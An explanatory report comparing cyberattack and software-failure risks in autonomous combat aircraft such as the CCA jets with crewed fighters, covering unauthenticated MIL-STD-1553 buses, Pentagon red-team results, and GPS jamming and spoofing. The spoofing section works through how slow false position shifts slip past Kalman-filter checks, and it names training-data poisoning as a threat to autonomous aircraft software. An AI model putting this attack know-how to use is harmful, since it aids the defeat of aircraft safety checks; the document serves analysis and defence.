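# Cyberattack and software failure in autonomous military aircraft, compared with crewed aircraft

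## What is an autonomous combat aircraft, and what does its software do in place of a pilot?

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed military aircraft whose software decides how to carry out a task that a person has set. If someone orders it to guard a stretch of airspace, for example, the software picks the route, points the sensors and manoeuvres against anything that enters it, as the crew would in an ordinary fighter. The main American examples are the uncrewed jets that the Air Force is buying through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme to fly alongside crewed fighters. There are currently two models, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. According to FlightGlobal, their first duties are to fire air-to-air weapons, take orders from pilots in other aircraft and send back sensor data.

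Giving these decisions to software changes what can go wrong. A pilot can get tired, misread a display or freeze, while software can contain an error for years before something triggers it. An enemy may also be able to feed the software false data or tamper with it on the ground. Whether the aircraft is better off depends partly on which decisions the software makes, and in most aircraft flying today it makes only some of them.

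### Three kinds of aircraft

Military aircraft differ in who steers, who chooses the tactics and who authorises the weapons.

| | Crewed aircraft | Remotely piloted aircraft | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers | A pilot on board | A crew on the ground, over a radio or satellite link | Software on board |
| Who chooses tactics | The pilot | The ground crew | Software on board, within a task that a person has set |
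| Who authorises weapons | The pilot, under orders | The ground crew, under orders | A person outside the aircraft, in present US plans |

The crew of the familiar MQ-9 Reaper flies it remotely from a ground station. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has no such crew. The U.S. Air Force slide briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes these jets as "Battle Managed" in teams and not "Flown". People tell the aircraft what they want and monitor the result. Anduril designed its jet around that idea. Tyler Gavin, one of its chief engineers, said in Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* that the company deliberately skipped the older model of putting a stick and throttle in a box.

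The entry on weapons is the least certain in the table. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) reports that people keep control of decisions to use force and that an engagement goes ahead with human authorisation "when appropriate". This is a newspaper's paraphrase of a plan, and "when appropriate" leaves room for cases in which nobody approves the individual shot. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reserves the term "fully autonomous weapon" for a device that searches for targets, decides to engage them and engages them on its own. The Cipher Brief, which gave his definition in 2024, reported that nobody had yet deployed one. In the same article, the retired general Philip Breedlove described a less clear-cut case, in which people configure a weapon, train it and launch it into an area they have chosen,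 where it recognises and kills targets by itself. So a person can "authorise" one missile at one aircraft, or authorise in advance an attack on anything that fits a description within a set area. Only the first arrangement needs a working radio link at the moment of firing, so the difference matters once an enemy starts jamming.

Real aircraft rarely fit a single category. An F-16 is crewed, but computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. A Reaper is remotely piloted, but it can follow a stored route when its link drops. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for research, carries people while software flies mock combat, so it counts as crewed however little those people do. In early 2026, Air Force Times reported that an autonomous YFQ-42A had spent more than four hours following commands from an operator on the ground, which superficially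 resembles remote piloting.

Control of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) can shift even within a single sortie. According to U.S. Air Force slides, maintenance staff launch the jet, air traffic control or the jet's own software directs it near the airfield while people monitor it, several different aircraft may give it tactical orders during the fight, and command centres track it throughout. The Air Force calls CCA "semi-autonomous", which is fair because its autonomy varies by function and by moment. A claim that the aircraft is or is not vulnerable therefore usually needs to specify which function is meant.

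### One order, from the commander to the wing

NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, described a test in which a simulated F/A-18 fighter acted as mission lead for BQM-177As, small jet drones that normally serve as targets. The lead ordered them to defend certain patrol locations. When simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those locations, the drones responded under the control of their own software. Suppose a fighter pilot gives the same order to a CCA.

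The leader could give a human wingman the order in a few words over the radio, and the wingman would fill in the rest from training and that morning's briefing. Software needs the order in a form it can process, specifying the area, the duration, the limits on height and distance, and the weapons. Anything the leader takes for granted must already be in the message or the program.

A data link, a radio that carries digital messages, sends the order to the jet. Equipment on board checks that the message comes from an authorised sender and decodes it. A human wingman would hear the order, recognise the leader's voice, and ask for a repeat if the instruction made no sense.

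The decoded order goes to the mission autonomy software, which turns it into manoeuvres and sensor use. The software chooses a patrol pattern and where to point the radar. When an intruder appears, it calculates a course to meet it and, if several drones are on patrol, selects which of them should go. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that is developing tactics for CCA, called this software "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. That description fits the software's tactical role, but it overstates the software's control over weapons if a person elsewhere still has to approve the shot.

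The mission autonomy software sends the flight-control software a demand for a certain heading, speed, height or turn. Many times a second, the flight-control software compares what the aircraft is doing with that demand, calculates how far each control surface should move and how much thrust the engine should give, and keeps the aircraft within the limits beyond which it would stall or break. Shield AI (2026), a company that sells mission autonomy software, similarly distinguishes platform autonomy, which keeps the jet stable and airworthy, from mission autonomy, which makes the tactical decisions. In a modern crewed fighter, the pilot's stick and throttle inputs are also demands, and very similar software carries them out. A crewed fighter therefore already has much of the same exposure to bad flight-control code, and most of the exposure that autonomy adds comes from the mission autonomy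 software.

Last, actuators (the motors or hydraulic rams in the wings and tail) move the surfaces, and the aircraft turns.

Sensors then send measurements back to the software. Gyroscopes, accelerometers, airspeed probes and a satellite navigation receiver measure the aircraft's motion and position. The software uses radar, infrared sensors and messages from other aircraft to track what else is in the sky. A pilot relies on eyes, inner ear and instruments, along with a general sense that something is off. If a measurement is false and no check catches it, the aircraft will do the wrong thing even if every later step works perfectly.

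If the intruder looks like a valid target, the decision to fire goes back to people. According to La Opinión, the jet shares the intruder's track, the force identifies it, and a pilot or authorised operator assigns the shot to the most suitable aircraft, crewed or uncrewed. A pilot flying a fighter alone would do all of this and then fire. The person supervising an uncrewed jet can also make mistakes, though they differ somewhat from a pilot's.

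### One company's software in another company's jet

The division between mission autonomy and flight control is also commercial, because the Air Force buys the aircraft and its tactical software separately. To make that possible, it owns a standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) quotes Col. John Dayton as saying that the standard defines clear interfaces between the aircraft and the autonomy software. An interface here is an agreed format for what each side sends the other. If an aircraft maker and a software company both keep to it, neither needs to know how the other's code works.

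The arrangement has worked in flight. In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that it had paired Sidekick, from RTX's subsidiary Collins Aerospace, with the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's Hivemind with the YFQ-44A. Its statement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, emphasized avoiding dependence on any single supplier. Each program has since flown both jets, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the public page for the standard. The page also describes a flight in which a YFQ-44A switched in the air from Hivemind to Lattice, Anduril's own program.

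Keeping the mission software separate from the flight software also has a safety argument behind it, besides the commercial one. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that engineers can update the mission software often without endangering the aircraft's basic airworthiness. An error in the tactical code should not make the jet go out of control, but the flight-control software cannot judge whether a command is wise. It will accurately fly a smooth turn towards the wrong aircraft, because that turn is well within every structural limit.

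Quick software updates would let commanders correct a bad tactic across an uncrewed fleet in a day, far less time than it takes to retrain several hundred pilots, but they could also spread a new mistake just as fast. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which summarises a Defense News report, says Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, change the software overnight and fly again the next day. Open Arsenal counts it as a benefit of A-GRA that the service can send new behaviour to the entire uncrewed fleet at once.

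### From the simulator to Emerald Flag

Software that fights other aircraft has a short public history. In August 2020, a program by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil at the final of the AlphaDogfight trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They fought in a simulator that gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no radar does.

Such software has flown a real aircraft, the X-62A. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in it during a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16 whose pilot had two or three thousand hours of experience. The two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. According to The Cipher Brief, Kendall told reporters that it was "roughly an even fight" and that the software would have done better against a less experienced pilot. He was judging a single flight, and his service was planning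 to buy more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that software now flies mock dogfights routinely and that DARPA's next aim is combat beyond visual range. That is a harder test for this comparison, because at long range the software depends entirely on sensors and links that an enemy can try to deceive.

CCA moved from prototype towards service during 2026, despite the crash of a YFQ-42A. The Air Force awarded production contracts for both jets in June and dropped the Y, which marks a prototype, from the names of the production versions. It also selected six companies to compete for the mission autonomy software, starting with Anduril, Collins and Shield AI. It expects to name one main software supplier by summer 2027, about a year after ordering the jets, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first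 CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

In October an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in flight. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot sent broad instructions, which the jet's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The software was Hivemind, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. On 26 October several CCA used Hivemind to fly in formation and practise tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. UA.News notes that Shield AI did not disclose how many jets took part or which model they were.

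Both models have also fired a missile, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. The targets were digital, in closed airspace over the Mojave Desert, so the shots tested the release of a weapon more than the ability to find and hit a real aircraft (Minadeo, 2026, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*). The published accounts of these flights mention no jamming, false signals or intrusion into the software, so they are good evidence that the system works when nobody interferes with it.

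The next step is Emerald Flag, an exercise run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to take part. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported their arrival on 3 December. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit told a conference in September that the jets would go through the whole sequence of an attack live for the first time, together with crewed fighters. He expected the exercise to be small, and he listed whether the radio works properly among the things to find out. As of early December the Air Force had published no results, and Minadeo reports that it has promised only "limited details" afterwards.

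### Fault, attack and failure

The comparison with crewed aircraft depends on distinguishing three terms that everyday speech uses loosely. A *fault* is an error already in the system, such as a wrong line of code or a bad entry in a map. An *attack* is a deliberate act against the system, such as jamming its radio with noise. A *failure* occurs when the aircraft can no longer do something it is supposed to do.

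A fault, a failure and an attack can each happen without the others. In the patrolling jet, a programmer's mistake in the code for some rare kind of intruder may go unnoticed for the aircraft's whole life and never matter, which is a fault without a failure. An enemy may jam satellite navigation while the jet still tracks its position well enough with its gyroscopes and accelerometers, which is an attack without a failure. A bird in the engine causes a failure without an enemy or bad code. The three can also combine, as when an attacker learns of the programmer's mistake and stages the rare case on purpose. Other attacks don't need a mistake, since even a flawless receiver loses a signal if the noise is strong enough.

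The terms "fault", "attack" and "failure" also apply to people, if a little awkwardly. A pilot who learned a procedure wrongly has something like a fault, a false instruction over the radio is an attack, and flying into a hillside is a failure, whatever the cause.

The distinction matters because the available records measure different things. Accident statistics cover failures, mostly in peacetime, while security researchers count faults they have found or attacks that succeeded in a laboratory. Comparing a list of flaws in drone software with the crash rate of a crewed fighter therefore does not show which is more vulnerable. Some failures also do not involve the loss of the aircraft. A CCA that loses its command link and flies home has failed to guard its patrol area, but the Air Force can send it out again the next day. A CCA that shoots down a friendly fighter has also failed, even if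 it flew perfectly from take-off to landing.

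## How open to cyberattack are crewed aircraft already, and what does autonomy add?

A modern crewed fighter depends on software for almost everything it does, so an attacker has many possible targets even with a pilot in the cockpit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, lists flying the aircraft, targeting its missiles and keeping the pilot's oxygen steady among the functions that software makes possible in weapon systems (*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, 2018). The report adds that attackers could also get in through radio and radar receivers, which are built to take in outside signals.

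Some of a crewed aircraft's exposure to cyberattack begins on the ground. An F-35 needs a set of mission data files, which determine how its sensors search and how it tells a hostile radar signal from a friendly one. According to the fiscal 2019 report from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base makes a separate set for each major region of the world. With the tools it had during the jet's development, the laboratory took several months to make each set. Someone who altered such a file could make the aircraft misread a threat without touching the code that flies it.

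Maintenance computers give attackers another route into an aircraft. The F-35's Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS, tracks and manages the aircraft's maintenance. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a squadron's ALIS server connects to a national hub, which connects through another server to Lockheed Martin's worldwide support network. Even if these connections were cut, malicious code could still get in on a USB stick or disc.

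### A data bus with no identity checks

Many fighters, including the F-16, connect their equipment using MIL-STD-1553, a standard that the US military introduced in the 1970s. It defines a data bus, a shared cable that links devices such as the navigation computer, the displays and the weapon stations. One device, the bus controller, directs all the traffic. It sends each command to a particular device's address, and that device either replies or accepts the data that follow. Each word on the bus lasts 20 bit-times. Three mark its start, 16 carry the content, and the last is a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect some errors caused by electrical noise.

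Nothing in those 20 bit-times proves who sent the word. A device acts on any well-formed command addressed to it, and the controller accepts any well-formed reply that arrives at the right moment. The parity bit does not help, because an attacker can calculate it as easily as the genuine equipment can.

This was a reasonable design for its time. The engineers were guarding against noise and broken wires, and attaching a rogue device would have required getting into a guarded hangar. Today an attacker might instead corrupt a legitimate device through a bad spare part or update, and send false messages from it. Adding a cryptographic signature, a code that only the genuine sender can produce, is difficult when a word holds 16 bits of content and devices must answer within millionths of a second. It would probably mean replacing equipment throughout the aircraft. However, an attacker can exploit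 this weakness only after reaching the bus.

Uncrewed aircraft inherited some design assumptions from crewed aircraft. Kim, Wampler and colleagues point out in *Cyber Attack Vulnerabilities Analysis for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2012) that the autopilot's general structure has not changed since engineers introduced it for crewed aircraft, when security against intruders was not a priority.

### What happened when testers attacked

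GAO reviewed security tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons still in development, with military teams playing the attacker. Nearly all the major programmes had flaws that could wreck a mission. One team of two people got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found passwords on the internet because the programmes had installed commercial software without changing the default passwords. In some cases, parts of a system shut down when the testers merely scanned it, which is about the most basic thing an intruder can do.

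One Pentagon test official told GAO that the speed of a break-in was a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy can spend months or years on one. How seldom the defenders reacted may be a better indicator. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed while deliberately making "noise". A third put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Flaws were not always fixed once found. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 that an earlier assessment had identified, and the testers used the remaining flaws to take control again.

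GAO withheld the names of the systems, which could include ships, radios and satellites as well as aircraft, so the one-hour break-in can't be taken as a figure for fighters. The programmes also still had time to fix problems before their weapons entered service. Some programme officials complained that the testers received more information than a real enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this complaint, saying that the extra access makes up for limits that no enemy faces. The testers seem to be right, since one team had only 41 hours with its system, most used only basic or moderate techniques, and some could not test the contractor's networks.

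The F-35 has a fuller public record than most crewed fighters, though much of it concerns tests that did not take place. DOT&E's fiscal 2021 report notes that the programme ran early cyber tests of the aircraft, its training systems, the mission data laboratory and ALIS. A later redacted report, DOT&E's *Assessment of Post-IOT&E F-35 Block 4 Operational Testing*, adds only tests of updated ALIS software and a newer version of the jet's equipment for telling friend from foe. The office's main classified report on the F-35 dates from February 2024. Capaccio reports in *Declassified Pentagon F-35 study details reliability, security woes for America’s costliest weapon* that the Pentagon later released a version with the findings on the jet's 24 most sensitive systems blacked out, but left in the remark that "the knowledge of actual aircraft vulnerability is limited".

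Cyber testing of the F-35 has progressed slowly since. In fiscal 2024 the testers began test attacks on the Eglin laboratory that makes the mission files, but they abandoned a test of the F-35's own data link because the equipment was in poor condition, and they postponed the first test of the radar. DOT&E wrote that many cyber deficiencies remained across the programme. The following year the team lost many staff, carried out only three of nine planned tests and found further deficiencies, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. It also had to work on permanently grounded aircraft that other engineers were using to develop software, which ruled out the more disruptive attacks. The programme office told Capaccio that it runs one of the Pentagon's most robust cyber testing programmes, and Lockheed expressed confidence in its layered defences. They may both be right, but the details needed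 to check are secret, and some of the relevant tests have not yet been done.

In August 2019, civilian ethical hackers under contract to the Air Force and the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service attacked a component of a crewed fighter, the F-15's Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station. *Hackers Find Serious Vulnerabilities in an F-15 Fighter Jet System* (2019) describes this as a device that collects imagery and other information from the jet's sensors. Seven people spent two days in a Las Vegas hotel suite attacking the device with malicious software, pliers and screwdrivers, and found flaws that would have let them shut it down completely, according to The Washington Post's *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet* (2019). The National Interest's *How to Kill an F-15 Eagle in Battle*, citing the Post, reports that the Air Force had tried to fix some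 of the flaws after the same group's tests the previous November.

Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief weapons buyer, was most surprised by how the hackers got in. They had used ports and functions that nobody had cut off and that the manufacturers did not know were in their supply chain, he said in remarks reproduced in RallyPoint's *How hackers breached an Air Force system*.

Another article in The National Interest (2019) overstated the result when it claimed that the team "gained access to an F-15 fighter". The hackers had access only to a device that is normally installed in the jet. If an attacker shut it down in flight, the Air Force would lose whatever the jet's cameras and sensors had recorded, but the attacker would not gain the flight controls. The test is therefore better evidence about the security of repairs and suppliers than about the risk of hijacking.

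### Which ways in does autonomy add?

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can feed signals, data or code into it. The comparison below shows how removing the pilot from the cockpit changes that surface, with the crewed fighter as the baseline. "Shared" means roughly the same exposure, "enlarged" means more, "reduced" means less, and "new" means an entry point that a crewed fighter barely has. These labels are based on how each kind of aircraft works, not on side-by-side tests.

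| Entry point | Crewed aircraft | Remotely piloted aircraft | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance equipment | Baseline: computers on the ground read out faults and load software | Shared: technicians use similar equipment | Shared: technicians use similar equipment |
| Mission files | Baseline: files shape what the sensors report, but a pilot can doubt the result | Shared: a crew on the ground can doubt it too | Enlarged: the files may also set areas, limits and weapon rules, which software applies literally |
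| Ground stations | Baseline: staff plan missions there, but nobody flies the jet from them | New: the crew flies the aircraft from one | New: people can assign tasks from one, though software on board does the steering |
| Data links | Baseline: links carry orders and tracks, and the pilot can fly without them | Enlarged: the link carries the flying itself | Enlarged: tasks and weapon approvals depend on the link, though steering does not |
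| Navigation receivers | Baseline: the pilot can compare the position with the view outside | Enlarged: the crew sees only what the cameras send back | Enlarged: only checks that engineers wrote in advance can catch a false position |
| Sensors | Baseline: a pilot interprets them and has eyes as well | Enlarged: the crew has no direct view | Enlarged: software acts on the data without a person in between |
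| Training data | Baseline: small, because a person chooses the tactics | Shared: a person still chooses the tactics | New: corrupted examples can shape what the aircraft does |
| Model updates | Baseline: ordinary software updates arrive slowly | Shared: the same applies | Enlarged: an update can change tactics across the fleet, perhaps overnight |
| Capture of an intact aircraft | Baseline: rare, since a jet usually crashes once its pilot ejects | Enlarged: an aircraft that loses its link may come down in one piece | Enlarged: the captor also gets the tactical software and can study it at leisure |
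| Cockpit and life support | Baseline: false displays or bad oxygen control can disable the pilot | Reduced: the displays are on the ground and nobody needs oxygen | Reduced: no pilot is on board to mislead or suffocate |

Most of the entries in the last column are existing problems that autonomy makes larger. A crewed fighter also has data links and navigation receivers, but more depends on them in an autonomous aircraft. Later sections cover what happens when an enemy cuts, hijacks or fakes them. Kim and colleagues distinguish attacks that stop a computer from behaving as programmed from attacks that leave the program intact and feed it false inputs. They give the example of a fully automated aircraft that receives a false satellite position, so its guidance works correctly but takes it to the wrong place. Their early study assumed that an attacker could corrupt the data and examined what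 would follow, so it shows how damage spreads through an autopilot but not how easily an attacker could cause it.

Training data is the clearest vulnerability that autonomy adds. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers write and others can read, but trained software gets its behaviour from examples. An enemy who slips false examples in among the real ones may therefore change what the software does without altering its code. *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* (Wilson and Donnelly, 2026) lists this data poisoning among the vulnerabilities that neural networks bring to autonomous drones, along with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the software misreads them. The paper is about ethics and does not measure how often either attack would work against a combat jet.

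Frequent updates could make an autonomous aircraft safer or less safe. Officials from one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months. A CCA should be able to receive some fixes much sooner, because its mission autonomy software is separate from its flight-control software, but testers still have to check the new code for vulnerabilities. DOT&E has warned that the F-35's more frequent updates are straining its cyber testers and will put capabilities into service without full security testing. The F-35's software versions take a year or more to reach the field, so a CCA whose software changes overnight is likely to face at least as much difficulty.

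Buying the airframe and the tactical software from different companies also adds suppliers, and so more places where an open port or an unwanted function could go unnoticed. Roper complained that manufacturers had not known about those in their own supply chain.

Newer aircraft such as CCAs have an advantage over older ones because their engineers can build in cybersecurity from the start, including authentication on the internal network. Adding it later is harder and costs more. According to GAO, the Pentagon paid little attention to cybersecurity when it bought weapons before about 2014, and it probably has an entire generation of systems whose designers did not adequately consider it. Outsiders cannot verify whether CCA engineers have built in these protections. The advantage shrinks when a new jet exchanges data with an old one, because an intruder in the older system may be able to reach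 the newer one through the connection.

### What a pilot can do about an intrusion

Suppose the navigation display shows a fighter over land while the pilot can see water below. The pilot can compare the satellite position with the one calculated from the gyroscopes and accelerometers, ask a wingman or a controller, and carry on using whatever equipment agrees. The pilot can do this even if no engineer foresaw the discrepancy. If the trouble seems to come from a data link, the radar or the autopilot, the pilot can turn it off.

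Other systems have to stay on, such as the flight-control computers of an F-16, which is unstable by design and can't be kept in the air without them. GAO notes that, in general, shutting a system down and restarting it, the usual remedy in an office, is a problem in an aircraft. F-35 pilots do sometimes reset their mission systems in flight when the software becomes unstable, which DOT&E says could have severe consequences in combat. A reset can clear a temporary fault, but malicious code in the stored program will start up again with the rest of the software.

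The pilot must also recognise the oddity as an attack, and the record on that is poor. In one of the tests that GAO reviewed, the attackers temporarily disabled a system by rebooting it, and its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another, the intrusion detector caught the attack, but its warning light was always red and people had stopped looking at it. Capaccio reports that the F-35's automatic fault diagnosis raised a false alarm about once an hour, where the requirement was one in 50 hours, so its users have good reason to dismiss a warning. Pilots have also tended not to report their in-flight resets, and ALIS cannot log them automatically, so investigators may never learn what a pilot noticed.

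Pilots cannot notice some intrusions. They cannot read the aircraft's code from the cockpit or tell that someone is copying its data. If an attacker has deleted the data on a missile's radar from the mission files, the pilot may get no warning of the missile, just as when there is no threat.

A pilot therefore has an advantage over software only when an attack makes equipment behave in a visibly strange way, the aircraft can do without that equipment, and there is still time to act. An autonomous aircraft can run checks many times a second and compare more measurements than a person could, without lapses in attention. But it will miss discrepancies its checks weren't designed to find, and a check that uses a corrupted file as its reference won't detect the corruption. Remote supervisors can add their own judgement, but they see only the data sent over the link.

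### Cheaper searches for flaws

The labour it takes to find a usable flaw has helped protect complicated military software. Skilled people are scarce, as the F-35's depleted test team shows, and 41 hours is little time to search. AI tools that can read code, try out inputs and follow up the results are reducing that labour for attackers and defenders alike, which threatens both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The danger is probably greatest in the commercial and open-source software that GAO says many weapon systems contain, because attackers can get that code without stealing it from the military. They still need a path to the aircraft to exploit a flaw, and defenders can run the same tools first. But defenders must then install the fix, and a crewed fighter that waits months for a tested one stays exposed in the meantime. An autonomous jet might get its fix sooner, though it also has more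 code that could contain flaws.

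## What happens when satellite navigation is jammed or faked?

An enemy can send an aircraft to the wrong place without finding any flaw in its code. A satellite navigation receiver must accept outside radio signals, and civil GPS signals carry nothing that proves who sent them. In 2026, Ukrainian strike drones repeatedly strayed into Finland and the Baltic states, and many officials blame false or jammed satellite signals. Crewed aircraft fly through the same interference, so the comparison with pilots can draw partly on real-world events.

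### Finding a position from travel times

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Its own clock is cheap, however, and an error of a millionth of a second puts the distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as one more thing to solve for. For each satellite *i*,

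ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, x the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. Position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns and the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and are very weak when they arrive, as the cybersecurity expert Alexander Litreev explains in The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles deep*. Received power falls with the square of distance. A transmitter 200 kilometres away is a hundred times closer than the satellite, so at equal power its signal arrives 10,000 times stronger. Jamming at that strength leaves the receiver without a position, but the receiver can detect that something is wrong.

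Spoofing makes a satellite navigation receiver calculate a false position. The receiver identifies each satellite by a known pattern of pulses. It generates its own copy of the pattern, lines the copy up with the incoming signal and keeps adjusting it as the aircraft moves. If a counterfeit signal lines up with the genuine one and is slightly stronger, the receiver starts following the counterfeit. The attacker can then shift the counterfeit's timing, which changes the calculated position without any break in reception.

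A cruder approach is to jam the receiver first, then send a false signal while it is searching for a real one. UNIAN's *Россия "угоняет" украинские дроны в воздухе и уводит их в сторону НАТО*, retelling a report in The Telegraph, describes Russia doing this to Ukrainian drones. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, added that Russia often also sends a time that is wrong by years or decades, which can make a drone's computer freeze or restart. In that case, the false signal causes harm by triggering a software fault.

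### How an aircraft tests each fix

Most aircraft do not rely on satellites alone. An inertial unit contains gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure every turn and change of speed, and software adds these up from a known starting point to estimate the aircraft's position. The unit takes in no radio signals, so nobody can jam it from a distance. But its small errors accumulate, and even a good aircraft unit drifts by about one nautical mile (1,852 metres) an hour.

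A Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing a prediction against a measurement, combines the two sources. In one direction of travel it works like this:

1. The filter uses the inertial measurements to predict a position p, with an uncertainty (variance) P.
2. A satellite fix z arrives, with variance R.
3. The filter calculates the gap between them, ν = z − p. If ν²/(P + R) is above a set limit, it rejects the fix.
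4. Otherwise it moves its estimate to p + Kν, where K = P/(P + R).

Suppose the prediction is accurate to 3 metres and the satellite fix to 4 metres. The gap between them should usually be within about 5 metres, since 3² + 4² = 5². A filter that tolerates three times that gap will reject a fix 100 metres from the prediction but accept one 5 metres away. K is 9/25, or 0.36, so accepting that fix moves the estimate 1.8 metres towards the false position, and the next prediction starts from there. An attacker can repeat this indefinitely, so the speed of the false shift matters more than its eventual size.

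Comparing satellite and inertial positions can reveal a false satellite position only if it shifts faster than the inertial unit drifts. A drift of one nautical mile an hour is about 0.5 metres a second. If an attacker shifts the satellite position by 0.3 metres a second, the two positions differ by 180 metres after ten minutes, but the inertial unit alone could be 300 metres out by then. After an hour, the figures are 1,080 and about 1,850 metres. Waiting longer doesn't reveal the attack, because both grow at a steady rate and the false shift stays within the unit's normal error. For a jet flying at 250 metres a second, a sideways shift of half a metre a second equals a course error of about a tenth of a degree.

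Faster shifts are detected, but not immediately. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) cites an earlier position-based check that took 15 seconds to detect a shift of 5 metres a second, which is ten times the drift of a good inertial unit. By then the false position was 75 metres off. The survey *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks* (2021) similarly concludes that Kalman filters detect only crude attacks with very large false shifts.

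Engineers can detect fake signals more reliably by checking them against the aircraft's motion from moment to moment. When a gust jolts the aircraft, the inertial unit registers the jolt immediately. Genuine satellite signals show it too, but fake ones show it only if the attacker has measured and copied it. In *Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers*, Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2016) worked out the worst possible false signal for a Boeing 747 on final approach. They concluded that an attacker would need unrealistically accurate tracking, with no delay, to defeat their monitor. Inside GNSS describes a similar technique that could miss an attacker who knows the aircraft's acceleration almost as it happens and lets the false position drift slowly. A fighter in a hard turn should therefore be difficult to deceive unnoticed, while an uncrewed jet flying smooth circuits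 over a patrol area gives its monitor less motion to compare.

The trained software that guides an autonomous aircraft may offer another way to detect faked signals. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, studied drones that use such software to keep clear of one another. Part of the software constantly estimates how well the flight is going, and they looked for sudden changes in that estimate. Their method caught slow false shifts in position more accurately than conventional detectors, with fewer false alarms. It has not yet been proven on a combat aircraft.

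### The White Sands experiment

In June 2012 a group led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin took over the navigation of a small uncrewed helicopter at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the aircraft as a Hornet Mini, a type used by police forces, about five feet long and ten pounds in weight. It used a Kalman filter to combine civil GPS with data from an altimeter, a magnetic compass and a small inertial unit.

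The helicopter hovered on autopilot about 60 feet up and 620 metres from the group's transmitter. Its receiver immediately locked onto the false signals. When the group then made the reported position drift in one direction, the autopilot flew the helicopter the other way to correct a nonexistent error.

The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height, but this was not enough to protect it from false GPS signals. Its filter still used vertical speed from GPS to predict where the aircraft would be next. In each of the last three trials, the researchers drove the aircraft downwards by making it appear to rise.

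The group controlled the helicopter only for short periods, and to keep control it had to know the aircraft's true position to within metres at every moment. Shepard and colleagues say that making a drone crash is fairly easy with such equipment, but fine control is hard. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, later called the control "rudimentary" and reported navigation errors that ended in a crash. The 2012 account mentions a safety pilot standing by to prevent a crash, but does not mention a crash happening.

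Shepard and colleagues also disagree with the helicopter's maker, Adaptive Flight, about how typical the target was. They say they tested the helicopter as sold. Adaptive Flight said its products had a mode for flying without GPS, which was off for the test, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012). Even if the maker is right, the mode would have helped only once something made the aircraft stop using its satellite fixes. The White Sands test therefore shows that an attacker can capture an aircraft built around civil GPS, but it is much weaker evidence that an attacker could capture a fast jet with encrypted signals and a good inertial unit.

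### Iran and the RQ-170

The experiment drew interest partly because six months earlier, in December 2011, Iran had captured an RQ-170, a remotely piloted surveillance aircraft operated by the CIA, with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer claimed in an interview that Iran had jammed the aircraft's link to its operators, which made the autopilot head for its base in Afghanistan using GPS alone. He said Iran then supplied false coordinates that placed the aircraft near its base, so it landed in Iran.

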